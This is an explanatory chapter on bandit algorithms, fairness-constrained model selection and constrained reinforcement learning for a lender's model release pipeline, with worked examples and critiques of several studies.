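A candidate model that passes its release gate may still do worse than the current model on real applicants. An A/B test can reveal this, but it sends a fixed share of people to the worse model until the test ends. A bandit algorithm changes the shares as results come in. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler with several machines has to spend some coins finding out which pays best, and wants to spend the rest on that machine. Researchers call trying out the options exploration, and using the best option found so far exploitation. For a lender, exploration means that a possibly worse model decides some people's applications.

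### Three ways to divide the cases

Suppose a lender has three models in service and already knows whether 1,000 of their decisions were right:

| | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 900 | 747 | 83% |
| Model 2 | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Model 3 | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The simplest bandit algorithm, epsilon-greedy, usually uses the model that has performed best so far, but picks a model at random for a fixed share of cases, $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 10%, Model 1 receives about 93% of new applicants. Models 2 and 3 receive about 3% each, although the lender knows much less about Model 3.

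The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm takes that uncertainty into account. It adds a bonus to each model's accuracy and uses the model with the highest total:

$$\text{accuracy} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

where $t$ is the number of decisions so far, $N$ is the number that this model made, and $c$ sets how much the algorithm explores. With $c = 0.1$, the totals are 0.839 for Model 1, 0.829 for Model 2 and 0.859 for Model 3. The next applicant therefore goes to Model 3, because it has had the fewest chances to show what it can do.

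Thompson sampling explores by drawing random numbers. It keeps a probability distribution over each model's true accuracy, draws one value from each distribution and uses the model with the highest draw. Model 1's draws stay close to 83%, while Model 3's vary widely and are higher than Model 1's a little over a quarter of the time. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the weaker models are chosen less often.

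### Bandits against older release rules

McClendon and colleagues, whose promotion rules appeared earlier, tested whether these three bandit algorithms choose models better than three established strategies: releasing every new model, releasing a new model if its validation score is higher, and A/B testing. They used US census records for predicting income and a dataset on bank fraud.

To imitate the passage of time, the researchers split each dataset into eight chunks and, after each chunk, trained a new model on all the data so far. Within a chunk, records arrived in batches, and a bandit could switch models between batches. The researchers scored only the last six chunks, because there was no choice of model in the first two. They used one metric per dataset. For the census data, this was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for high earners and for low earners. For the fraud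 data, it was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the rare cases with fewer false alarms. Only 1.1% of the fraud records were fraudulent, so random guessing would score about 0.011.

| Strategy | Census | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A/B testing | 0.657 | 0.0545 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.642 | 0.0690 |
| UCB | 0.640 | 0.0529 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.612 | 0.0548 |
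| Higher validation score | 0.600 | 0.0649 |
| Release every new model | 0.592 | 0.0523 |

A/B testing performed best on the census data, ahead of every bandit, and epsilon-greedy performed best on the fraud data. The paper concludes that bandits with suitable settings outperformed the traditional methods on both datasets, and that epsilon-greedy matched or beat the best method on both. Neither claim holds for the census data. The paper also criticises validation for often releasing overfitted models on the fraud data, meaning models that had fitted their training records too closely to work on new ones. But validation kept the same early model throughout and came second. The table does support the weaker claim that epsilon-greedy was the only strategy in the top two on both datasets.

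Even the fraud result is uncertain. Epsilon-greedy beat validation in three of the six chunks and lost in the other three, and the paper gives no margins of error. The researchers also deliberately overfitted the fraud models so that only the early ones worked well on new data, which favoured any strategy that stayed with an early model. The exploration rate mattered too. On the census data, rates of 50% and 70% did worse than 10% and 30%, and a lender can't replay the same year with several rates to find the best one.

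The census results are weak evidence that bandits do better when conditions change. A/B testing led epsilon-greedy in the first four scored chunks, but its score fell from 0.71 to about 0.60 over the test. Epsilon-greedy stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and was ahead in the last two chunks.

The bandits used an odd reward. A model received 1 if the score on the latest batch was higher than on the batch before, and 0 otherwise. A model that scored 0.90 on every batch would receive nothing, while one that rose from 0.60 to 0.61 to 0.62 would receive a reward each time. Whichever model was in use would also be rewarded when a batch was easy. A reward based on the score itself would avoid rewarding a poor model merely for improving.

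McClendon and colleagues reported no results for separate groups, although the fraud data would have allowed it. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced that dataset partly to test fairness. It consists of six synthetic versions of a real bank's records, each with a million rows and a controlled type of bias, and includes applicants' age, income and employment status. The records are applications to open an account, not transactions as McClendon and colleagues describe them. A false alarm therefore means that the bank refuses an account to an honest person, and Jesus and colleagues point out that holding an account is a basic right in the European Union. A strategy could have scored well while refusing many more honest older applicants than honest younger ones.

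### Including the gap in the reward

A bandit can take a fairness gap into account if the gap is part of what it maximises. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, define the utility of a model as

$$U = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{gap} - \text{cost}$$

where the cost is the price of one prediction, in the same units as accuracy, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the user chooses. This is a weighted sum, with the drawbacks that any fixed weight has in a model search. Suppose that one model has an accuracy of 0.92 and a gap of 0.15, another has an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.05, and both cost the same:

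| $\lambda$ | Accuracy 0.92, gap 0.15 | Accuracy 0.90, gap 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| 0.2 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.885 |

The preferred model changes at $\lambda = 0.2$, because the less accurate model is two points lower in accuracy but has a gap ten points smaller. Live data cannot settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Kher and colleagues likewise treat $\lambda$ as a policy preference that somebody has to state.

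Their method is a form of Thompson sampling. For each model, it keeps one distribution for accuracy and a separate one for each group's approval rate. When an applicant arrives, the software does the following:

1. It draws an accuracy and an approval rate for each group from every model's distributions.
2. It takes the difference between the drawn approval rates as the gap, and calculates each model's utility.
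3. It uses the model with the highest utility to decide the application.
4. It immediately updates that model's approval rate for the applicant's group, and updates its accuracy when the true outcome arrives.

Suppose a model has approved 160 of 400 people in group A and 6 of 20 in group B. The approval rates drawn for group A stay near 40%, but those for group B typically range from about 22% to 42%. The gap between the drawn rates may be 15 points for one applicant and close to zero for the next, so the software keeps trying the model until it has seen enough people from group B.

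The applicant's own group does not affect which model handles the application. This prevents the software from sending all of group A to one model and all of group B to another, which in US lending could amount to disparate treatment. It also prevents the software from learning faster by choosing whom to test a model on.

### Why small groups slow learning

The usual measure of a bandit's performance is regret, the total utility lost by not using the best model from the start. Kher and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected regret. With enough models to choose from and no delay in outcomes, it grows in proportion to

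$$\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}}\right)\sqrt{N\,T \log T}$$

where $N$ is the number of models, $T$ is the number of cases and $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share of the population. With $\lambda = 1$, the factor in brackets is 2.4 for two groups of equal size and 6.3 if the smallest group makes up 3.6% of the population. In that case, only about 36 of the first 1,000 people a model handles come from that group, so its approval rate remains uncertain for a long time. With fewer models, the limit has another term, which also rises as the smallest group shrinks.

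Kher and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. In four, the bandits chose among 18 trained classifiers, some of them deliberately biased. In the other three, the bandits chose among language models or groups of human annotators. Each test used 50,000 cases, and the researchers averaged the results of 10,000 runs. The table gives the average loss per case, in percentage points, on two datasets for predicting income. The smallest racial group makes up 14.6% of the Adult data and 3.6% of a newer dataset, ACSIncome.

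| | Adult, accuracy only | Adult, gap only | ACSIncome, accuracy only | ACSIncome, gap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in turn | 3.52 | 9.27 | 7.12 | 21.37 |
| UCB | 1.54 | 6.47 | 2.48 | 15.12 |
| Epsilon-greedy (10%) | 0.55 | 2.44 | 1.00 | 5.15 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.55 | 2.42 | 0.68 | 1.50 |

Thompson sampling had the lowest loss in 12 of 14 comparisons and was within 0.1 points of the best in the other two. The comparisons covered accuracy alone and the gap alone on each of the seven datasets. UCB did badly on the gap because it optimistically assumes that each model's gap is as small as the data allow, which is zero as long as the plausible approval rates for the two groups overlap. It can therefore treat an unfair model as fair for longest when one group is small.

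These results are good evidence that Thompson sampling suits the problem when data are plentiful and conditions are stable. The researchers drew cases at random from fixed test sets, so the data did not drift over time. A lender with 1,000 applications a month would need more than four years to collect 50,000 cases. Kher and colleagues found that the method failed mainly when there were 10,000 cases or fewer, or when outcomes took a long time to arrive. Subtracting the gap can also reward levelling down, as in any search that uses a gap.

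Every test case also had a known answer, but a lender learns outcomes only for the people it approves. Suppose a strict model approves 100 applicants, of whom 98 repay, while a more generous one approves 600, of whom 540 repay. If the bandit counts only known outcomes, the strict model is 98% accurate and the generous one 90%. The bandit would shift applicants to the strict model even if that model had refused hundreds of people who would have repaid.

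### A minimum result for every group

A team can require a minimum result in every group instead of subtracting a gap. Zhu, Wu and Zheng (2026), in *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations*, look for the option with the best average among those that meet the minimum. They give an example with three treatments and two equally large groups, where the minimum acceptable result is zero. Treatment B's result in group 2 can be any value slightly below zero, such as −0.1:

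| Treatment | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Meets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −0.1 | 0.45 | No |
| C | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | No |

An ordinary bandit that maximises the average would settle on C, which harms group 2, whereas one that maximises the minimum would settle on A. Establishing that B's result in group 2 is slightly below zero would take many trials, but these are unnecessary because B's average is too low to beat A. To rule out C, the software has to collect enough results in group 2 to show that the treatment fails there.

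Zhu and colleagues' algorithm sets these priorities as data comes in. At each step, it considers the possible true results that would make a different treatment the right choice, and finds the set that best fits the data. It then tests the combinations of treatment and group that would do most to rule that set out. In a simulation with 100 treatments and three groups, it found the right treatment 96% of the time after 12,000 observations. A method that used only averages to decide what to test, but applied the same minimum at the end, found it 39% of the time.

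They also compared a firm minimum with a penalty for falling below it. One option had an average of 0.70 but scored only 0.05 in one of three groups, where the minimum was 0.2. The best option that met the minimum had an average of 0.55. With a penalty weight of $\gamma$, the score of the unfair option is

$$0.70 - \frac{\gamma}{3} \times 0.15$$

so it wins whenever $\gamma$ is below 3. The firm minimum needed 853 observations on average to reach a decision. The penalty needed between 969 and 3,179, depending on its weight. Of the four weights tested, the two closest to the tipping point, 1 and 5, were the slowest. In this example, a team that knows its minimum has no reason to prefer the penalty.

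#### The stroke trial

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients between 1991 and 1996 and gave them aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They counted an outcome as safe if the patient was alive after 14 days without another stroke or certain other serious events, such as major bleeding. They required a safe outcome for at least five in six patients (83.3%) in each of two age groups.

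| Treatment | Under 80 | 80 or older | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.1% | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Aspirin only | 89.3% | 84.3% | 87.9% |
| Heparin only | 87.5% | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| Both | 87.1% | 78.4% | 84.6% |

Giving neither drug has the best average outcome, but it does not do well enough for older patients, so the method chooses aspirin. Compared with giving neither drug, aspirin leads to about five more safe outcomes among older patients and six fewer among younger ones for every 1,000 patients with the same mix of ages. This is not levelling down, because the older group gains.

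The choice depends on where the minimum is set. At 82%, giving neither drug would win, and at 85% no treatment would qualify. With fewer than 1,400 older patients on each treatment, the rates for aspirin and for neither drug have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the trial can't establish whether either true rate is above or below 83.3%. The case shows how a minimum can change the winner, but it is not evidence about how to treat strokes. Zhu and colleagues note that longer-term outcomes could give a different pattern.

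In repeated simulations with 6,000 patients drawn from the trial's records, the algorithm chose aspirin 73.7% of the time. Assigning patients evenly, as the original trial did, led to the same choice 63.4% of the time. So even a well-designed test would often have picked another treatment or found none acceptable.

The method also assumes that everyone must receive the same treatment. A doctor could give aspirin only to the older patients, which on these figures would raise the overall rate to 88.5% without making either group worse off. Using age this way is normal in medicine, but a lender that applied a different model to each racial group would have a serious legal problem. A single model with a minimum for each group may therefore be the lender's best option.

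### Limiting losses against the current model

Once a lender has a model that works tolerably well, it may want to limit how much exploration can cost. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) introduced a family of algorithms for companies that need to maintain revenue while they explore. A later paper, *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), states the limit in terms of the rewards actually received:

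$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\, t\, \mu_0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

Here $r_s$ is the reward from case $s$, $\mu_0$ is the average reward of a default option, such as the current model, and $\alpha$ is the share of that reward that the company is willing to lose. The limit applies at every point in the test. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the default is the company's existing strategy.

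According to *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), these algorithms first find the option that UCB would choose. They use it if the total would stay within the limit, and otherwise use the default. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares this to a budget, because each case the default handles allows some more exploration later.

Suppose the current model is right 83% of the time and $\alpha$ is 5%. Each case it handles adds about 0.04 to the budget, and each wrong decision by the candidate uses up about 0.79. If the software counts every decision by an untried candidate as wrong, the current model has to handle about 19 cases for each one the candidate handles. Once the results show that the candidate is right at least 79% of the time, its cases no longer reduce the budget on average, and it can be given more of them.

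The limit protects the lender's total number of correct decisions, but the losses can still fall on one group. Over 10,000 cases, it allows 415 fewer correct decisions than the current model would make. If 2,000 of the applicants are in group B and all the extra mistakes fall on them, their accuracy drops by almost 21 percentage points. The lender could set a separate limit for each group, which would allow at most 83 extra mistakes in group B. That allowance would grow more slowly than the shared one, so testing the candidate on group B would take longer.

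A stricter version, used in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), requires each chosen action to have at least a set fraction of the default's reward in the same round. This comes closer to protecting individuals, because good results for earlier applicants can't make up for a bad decision about a later one. But it depends on predicting the reward for each case well, which is hardest for the kinds of people the lender knows least about.

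### Measuring inequality in an A/B test

All the group limits so far require the company to know which groups to compare. The professional network LinkedIn developed a way to look for unequal effects without naming the groups first. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, apply the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to quantities such as each user's number of visits:

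$$A = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,1-\eta}\right)^{1/(1-\eta)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the result for user $i$, $n$ is the number of users and $\eta$ is how much the company dislikes inequality. The index is zero if everyone has the same result.

Suppose ten people each visit a site once a day, and either of two new features would double the daily total to 20 visits. With the first feature, everybody visits twice. With the second, five people visit four times and five stop coming. Both features would have the same average in an ordinary A/B test. With $\eta = 0.5$, the Atkinson index is 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. A company using that value of $\eta$ would value the 20 unequal visits the same as 10 equal ones.

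To choose $\eta$, LinkedIn's researchers ask decision-makers how much they would give up for a more equal result. In one question, half of the users account for 95% of a million weekly visits, and the decision-maker states the lowest total number of visits they would accept if that share fell to 70%. If a feature then raises the index by 0.01, this person would give up about 1% of all visits to avoid it.

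The comparison also has to include people outside the test. Suppose a company tests a feature only on its moderately and highly active users, and the moderately active ones become more active. Inequality among the tested users falls, but the least active users are further behind everyone else. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect on the whole site.

LinkedIn applied the method to thousands of experiments over more than a year, and staff met monthly to discuss those with the largest effects. They found that changes with no effect on average often helped some users and hurt others. In one case, promoting a feature did no harm on average to the rest of the site but increased inequality in engagement, and the company eventually cancelled it. Other changes reduced inequality, including faster pages and a version of the app for slow connections. One company's experience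 can't show how common such effects are elsewhere, and LinkedIn disguised the size of its published example to protect confidential data.

The index does not depend on who is at the top and who is at the bottom. If men make four visits each and women two, and a new feature reverses this, the index stays the same. For yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals, it would also provide no information beyond the overall approval rate, because when every result is 0 or 1, the index depends only on the share of people who get a 1. A lender could apply it to the amount of credit each person receives, but would still need group comparisons to find discrimination.

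### Who bears the risk of exploration

Exploration helps later applicants but harms some earlier ones. An applicant wrongly refused by a weak model gains nothing from the better model the lender later chooses. Patients in clinical trials normally consent, while loan applicants and website users often don't know they are part of a test.

Bandits can reduce the number of people whose cases are decided by a worse model. If a lender with 1,000 applications a month divides them equally between a good model and a bad one, the bad one decides 6,000 cases in a year. In the example with three models, epsilon-greedy would send about 800 people a year to the two models that look worse. This is a strong argument for bandits when the lender already has good reason to think one model is worse. However, a fixed exploration rate keeps sending people to worse models after it is clear which model is best,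 so the rate should fall over time unless conditions are changing.

Sending less traffic to a model also leaves less evidence about its fairness. Each of those two models would handle about 400 people a year, of whom perhaps 80 are in group B. With approval rates near 30%, the measured gap in approval rates between groups would have a standard error of almost six percentage points. The bandit could therefore drop a model that treats the groups equally, or gradually favour one that does not, and nobody could tell.

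Fair exploration can mean testing treatments on more of the people it is meant to protect. In the stroke simulations, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm tested two combinations of treatment and age group especially often because their results were close to the minimum. Based on the trial's figures, these were older patients on aspirin and older patients on neither drug. Researchers can't learn whether a treatment is safe for a vulnerable group unless members of that group try it. The extra testing is easier to justify if the group also benefits from the results.

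*Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different idea of fairness. Its algorithm looks for the best treatment for each group and guarantees every treatment a minimum share of the trials within each group. This prevents an experiment from neglecting a treatment that might suit a small group, but it needs more participants and keeps assigning some people to treatments that look worse. The algorithm's accuracy guarantee weights each group's chance of a wrong answer by the group's size. With a 5% limit on the weighted error, the algorithm could always choose the wrong treatment for a group that makes up 4% of participants and still satisfy the guarantee.

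Automated rollouts often measure how many people a failure affects but not who they are. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella, 2022) defines the harm from a software fault as the share of users exposed multiplied by the time needed to fix it. For the same repair time, a fault that affects a random 10% of users counts the same as one that affects everyone who relies on a screen reader, when that group is also 10% of users.

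A lender can avoid much of this risk by first running the candidate in shadow mode, where it scores applications without deciding them. If the candidate would refuse someone whom the current model approves, the lender still learns whether that person repays. If both models make the same decision, the case does not affect the comparison. The lender needs live exploration only for people whom the candidate would approve and the current model would refuse. It can approve a random sample of them, within a fixed budget for losses, without refusing anyone a loan for the sake of the test. To limit the harm from defaults, the lender should keep the trial loans small and not pursue borrowers for debts that its experiment encouraged them to take on.

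## Safe reinforcement learning for decisions over time

A release gate or an A/B test compares models on the people who apply during the test. After release, a model's decisions affect those people's finances, whether they apply again and which repayment records the next model learns from. A gap between groups that looked acceptable in the test can therefore widen over the following years. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a one-off test on an online platform cannot show whether a fairness measure works, because its effects emerge as users and the system respond to each other.

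Reinforcement learning is a way to choose actions when each one affects what happens next. The software tries actions, receives rewards and learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Bandit algorithms also learn from rewards, but in their usual form they assume that a lender's choice today does not change who applies tomorrow. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on specified harms or risks, so in principle a lender could use it to limit the harm its releases do over several years.

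### When a loan lowers the borrower's score

In 2018 Liu and colleagues showed that a fairness rule can harm the group it is supposed to help. Jabbari and Wang (2026) use a similar model in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. They summarise the earlier finding that repeatedly enforcing demographic parity or equal true positive rates can stop a group's credit scores from improving and widen the gap between groups. Sometimes the outcome is worse than if the lender had maximised its profit.

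This can happen because a loan changes the borrower's score as well as the lender's profit. If $p$ is the chance of repayment, then

$$\text{expected profit} = p\,U^+ + (1-p)\,U^- \qquad \text{expected score change} = p\,C^+ + (1-p)\,C^-$$

where $U^+$ and $C^+$ are the gains from a repayment, and $U^-$ and $C^-$ are the losses from a default, written as negative numbers. Suppose a repayment earns the lender 1 unit and adds 10 points to the borrower's score, while a default costs the lender 4 units and takes 20 points off the score:

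| Chance of repaying | Lender's expected profit | Expected change in the borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +7 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +2.5 |
| 60% | −1 | −2 |

A lender that maximises profit approves people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, while borrowers' scores rise on average if their chance is above 67%. Suppose the lender has to approve more people in group B to equalise approval rates. If the extra borrowers have a 75% chance of repaying, the lender loses money but the group's average score rises. If they have a 60% chance, the lender loses money and the group's average score falls. The demographic parity gap is zero in both cases.

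Both papers assume that the lender never profits from a loan that lowers the borrower's expected score. That leaves out lenders whose fees are high enough to make harmful loans profitable.

### How decisions change later applicants

Decisions also affect who applies. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) describes a lending simulator in which each approval encourages more applications from the same group, while repeated refusals discourage them. The effect of an approval fades over time. In the simulator, groups also apply more as they become wealthier relative to the rest of the population.

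Such changes can make a fairness measure misleading. The lender's first model approved 600 of 800 applicants in group A and 90 of 200 in group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. Suppose that half of the people it refused give up, and that everyone else applies again the next year and gets the same decision. The model then approves 86% of 700 applicants in group A and 62% of 145 in group B. The gap has fallen to 24 points, although nobody has received a better decision. The lender also has fewer records from group B for training and testing its next model. It should therefore track how many people apply from each group as well as how many it approves.

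Fairness gaps can also change at different speeds under different algorithms. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated systems that decide where to send police in Baltimore, with feedback from earlier deployments. One algorithm, long-term kernel density estimation, turns past crime locations into a smooth map of risk. Its fairness gap between neighbourhoods changed more slowly than the other algorithms' gaps in 75% of scenarios, but its racial gap changed the slowest in only 50% or 37.5%, depending on the measure. Two systems that look equally fair on the first day may therefore differ quite a lot in fairness later.

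Closing a gap between groups once may not keep it closed. In the simplified model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two groups with equal advantages reach parity on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly pushes them apart temporarily. When one group has a small advantage, network effects amplify it and the gap lasts. These simulations show how feedback can produce unfairness, but they can't measure how often this happens among real applicants.

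### The short-term and long-term cost of fairness

A lender may resist a fairness limit because it reduces profit. Jabbari and Wang measure this loss by the price of fairness, the worst-case share of maximum profit that the lender gives up to meet the limit. If the most profitable policy earns 100 and the most profitable fair policy earns 60, that share is 0.4. Their limit applies to the gap between the groups' average scores after the loans, rather than to the share of each group approved.

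Jabbari and Wang prove that, over a single round of lending, the price of fairness can come close to 1 as the permitted gap approaches zero, even if the two groups' scores have almost the same distribution. Over many rounds, however, a lender can invest in people like the 75% borrowers above. It loses money on them at first, but their scores tend to rise until they become profitable. They prove that a simple policy of this kind can narrow the gap and eventually cost little or nothing compared with maximising profit.

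The long-term result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that scores have a maximum, so borrowers at the top stop improving while others catch up. In one version of the proof, each success must also reduce the chance of failure by at least two thirds, and the people the lender invests in must hardly ever default. If group A's advantage is 10 points on a 100-point scale, the chance of default for the people the lender invests in must be below 10% divided by a large constant. With a constant of 10, the limit is 1%, which rules out the 75% borrowers. A lender would lose money on a borrower who met this limit only if one default cost it more than 99 times the profit from one repayment.

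A simulation with less demanding assumptions gave a similar result. Jabbari and Wang followed a million artificial borrowers for 100 rounds under four policies: maximising immediate profit, investing in rising scores, keeping the expected gap within 0.01, and forcing it to zero in every round. Investing narrowed the gap and earned more in total than the other three. The researchers used real credit scores only in their single-round experiments, so the simulation is weak evidence of how much a real lender would gain. It better supports the argument that the cost of fairness should not be judged by the first year's profits. A lender must still be able to afford the early losses, and equal average scores can hide large differences within each group.

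### A release pipeline as a constrained Markov decision process

A pipeline's release decisions also build on each other. A constrained Markov decision process is a model of decisions over time in which a policy maximises reward while one or more expected costs stay below set limits. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace this framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The lender could define its parts as follows:

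| Part | In the lender's pipeline |
|---|---|
| State | The current model, any candidate, their recent results for each group, the number of new labels and the amount of drift |
| Actions | Keep the current model, retrain, release the candidate or roll back |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state after each action |
| Reward | Correct decisions, minus the cost of computing and staff time |
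| Cost | Reliable borrowers in group B whom the model refuses |
| Limit | The largest expected cost that the lender will accept |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past. For example, if earlier refusals have discouraged people from applying, the state must include some measure of that.

The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

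$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \leq d$$

Here $d$ is the limit, and $J$ and $J_c$ are the expected totals of reward and cost under the policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right] \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right]$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. A lender with several limits adds one constraint for each.

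Discounting future harm the way lenders normally discount money is questionable. With monthly steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, a wrongful refusal two years from now counts only 29% as much as one today, so a policy could meet the limit by postponing harm. The lender could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each year.

If the problem is small and the transition probabilities are known, standard software can solve it exactly. A lender does not know how applicants will respond to each release, so it has to estimate the transitions or learn from experience. It also cannot fully observe the cost in the table, because for most of the people it refused, it never finds out whether they would have repaid.

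### How the multiplier changes during learning

Many methods enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the price of each unit of cost, as in a constrained model search. At each round, the software finds the policy with the highest $J(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$, then updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\right)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the price changes.

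Suppose the lender has only two policies. One releases new models quickly, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4. The other is cautious, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 1. Each unit of cost represents 100 reliable borrowers refused in a year, and the limit is 2.5, or 250 people. With a starting multiplier of zero and a step size of 0.5, learning proceeds like this:

| Round | Multiplier | Fast policy's score | Cautious policy's score | Policy used | Cost |
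|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Fast | 4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 7 | 5.25 | Fast | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | Cautious | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 7 | 5.25 | Fast | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | Cautious | 1 |

From then on, the multiplier alternates between 0.75 and 1.5, and the software between the two policies. The average cost is 2.8 after ten rounds and 2.53 after 100, so it approaches the limit from above. If each round were a year of real lending, the lender would wrongly refuse 800 people in the first two years, when it had meant to allow at most 500 wrongful refusals.

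A smaller step size would make this worse. At 0.1, the software would use the fast policy for the first nine rounds. Starting with a high multiplier would avoid the early violations, but the lender would have to know roughly how high it needed to be.

### Limits on average and limits on every run

The best solution here is to use each policy half the time, which gives an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 2.5, exactly the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy in a constrained problem may need to be random, because a single fixed choice either breaks the limit or gives up reward unnecessarily.

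An average limit can still allow a lot of harm in a single year. If the lender tosses a coin each January and uses the chosen policy for the whole year, it wrongly refuses 400 people in half of all years. If the limit applied to every year, the lender could use only the cautious policy, and its reward would fall from 8 to 6. The cautious policy's cost of 1 is also an expected value, so it could come from nine years with no wrongful refusals and one with 1,000.

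Some applications need a limit that holds at every step, not just on average. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot motor that can break if it exceeds its maximum force once, and a car that must never get too close to another. For the lender, an average limit might be acceptable for computing costs, since it can offset overspending this year by spending less next year. An average limit on wrongful refusals is harder to justify, because refusing fewer reliable borrowers next year does not compensate those it wrongly refused this year.

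### Many overlapping groups

Averaging over policies causes a similar problem when there are many groups to protect. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics can be combined to form more than a million groups. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that give every such group a minimum expected reward without listing them all.

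Their approach adapts the two-player game of the reductions method. The player who sets the penalties searches for the group that the policy serves worst, instead of checking every group, and raises the penalty for neglecting it. This search is an ordinary optimisation problem. The researchers prove that the method can solve it efficiently for groups defined by combinations of characteristics, provided that it can also solve the usual unconstrained reinforcement learning problem.

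The result is a mixture of policies that meets every minimum on average. Eaton and colleagues warn that any one policy in the mixture may badly violate the minimum for some group. They therefore count violations but give no credit for doing better than required. In the lender's example, the fast policy exceeds the limit by 1.5 and the cautious one is 1.5 below it, so an even mixture meets the limit on average. Under the stricter rule, the cautious policy counts as zero and the same mixture has an average violation of 0.75, so only the cautious policy would be acceptable.

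The experiment was much smaller than the problem the methods are designed for. The software moved around a small network of points, which the researchers divided into three groups by number of connections. Without a fairness limit, the best policy was to go to a point with many connections and stay there. When the researchers required an average reward of at least 0.04 for each group, all three groups reached it after a few rounds of learning. One group consisted of a single point, which the software had to visit especially often. Raising the minimum reduced the total reward.

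The three groups did not overlap, so the experiment did not test the main purpose of the work. The researchers also used a simpler algorithm than the ones they had proved efficient. This simpler algorithm eventually converges, but in theory it could take an extremely long time.

### What different methods guarantee

Other methods try to prevent violations while the software is still learning or making decisions. They protect different things and depend on different information:

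| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods | The final solution, which may be a mixture, meets the limit on average | The problem meets certain mathematical conditions, and violations during learning are acceptable |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Each new policy stays close to the limit | Updates are small and cost estimates are accurate |
| Conservative sets of policies | With high probability, every policy used in learning has an expected gap within the limit | The lender already has a policy that it knows to be fair |
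| Fairness shields | The measured gap stays within the limit over a set period | Software can override decisions and knows each person's group |
| Conformal policy control | Expected harm from the next decision stays at or near a chosen level | The lender has a safe policy, knows the probability of each action and faces a stable population |

#### Moving in small steps

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, allows each update to change the policy only slightly, so data from the old policy can give a reasonable estimate of the new one's cost. Suppose the lender starts with the cautious policy, and each update can raise the chance of using the fast one by at most ten percentage points. The expected cost rises by 0.3 at a time and reaches the limit of 2.5 after five updates, where the method stops. In practice, the method relies on approximations, so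 a policy can still exceed the limit.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this uncertainty by estimating an upper and a lower value for each group's expected reward. They use a policy only if the difference between one group's upper value and the other's lower value is within the limit. Suppose the estimates are 8.0 for group A and 7.6 for group B, each with a margin of 0.5, and the limit is 1. The largest plausible gap is 8.5 − 7.1, or 1.4, so the software cannot use the policy yet. Once more data have reduced the margins to 0.2, the largest plausible gap is 0.8 and the software can use the policy.

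Until some policy qualifies, the software collects data with a starting policy already known to be fair. Learning is slower if that policy's gap is close to the limit, because there is less room to try other policies. Song and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy used during learning has an expected gap above the limit. This is stronger than a guarantee about the average over all rounds, but it covers only the expected gap, so the actual gap in any one round could exceed the limit.

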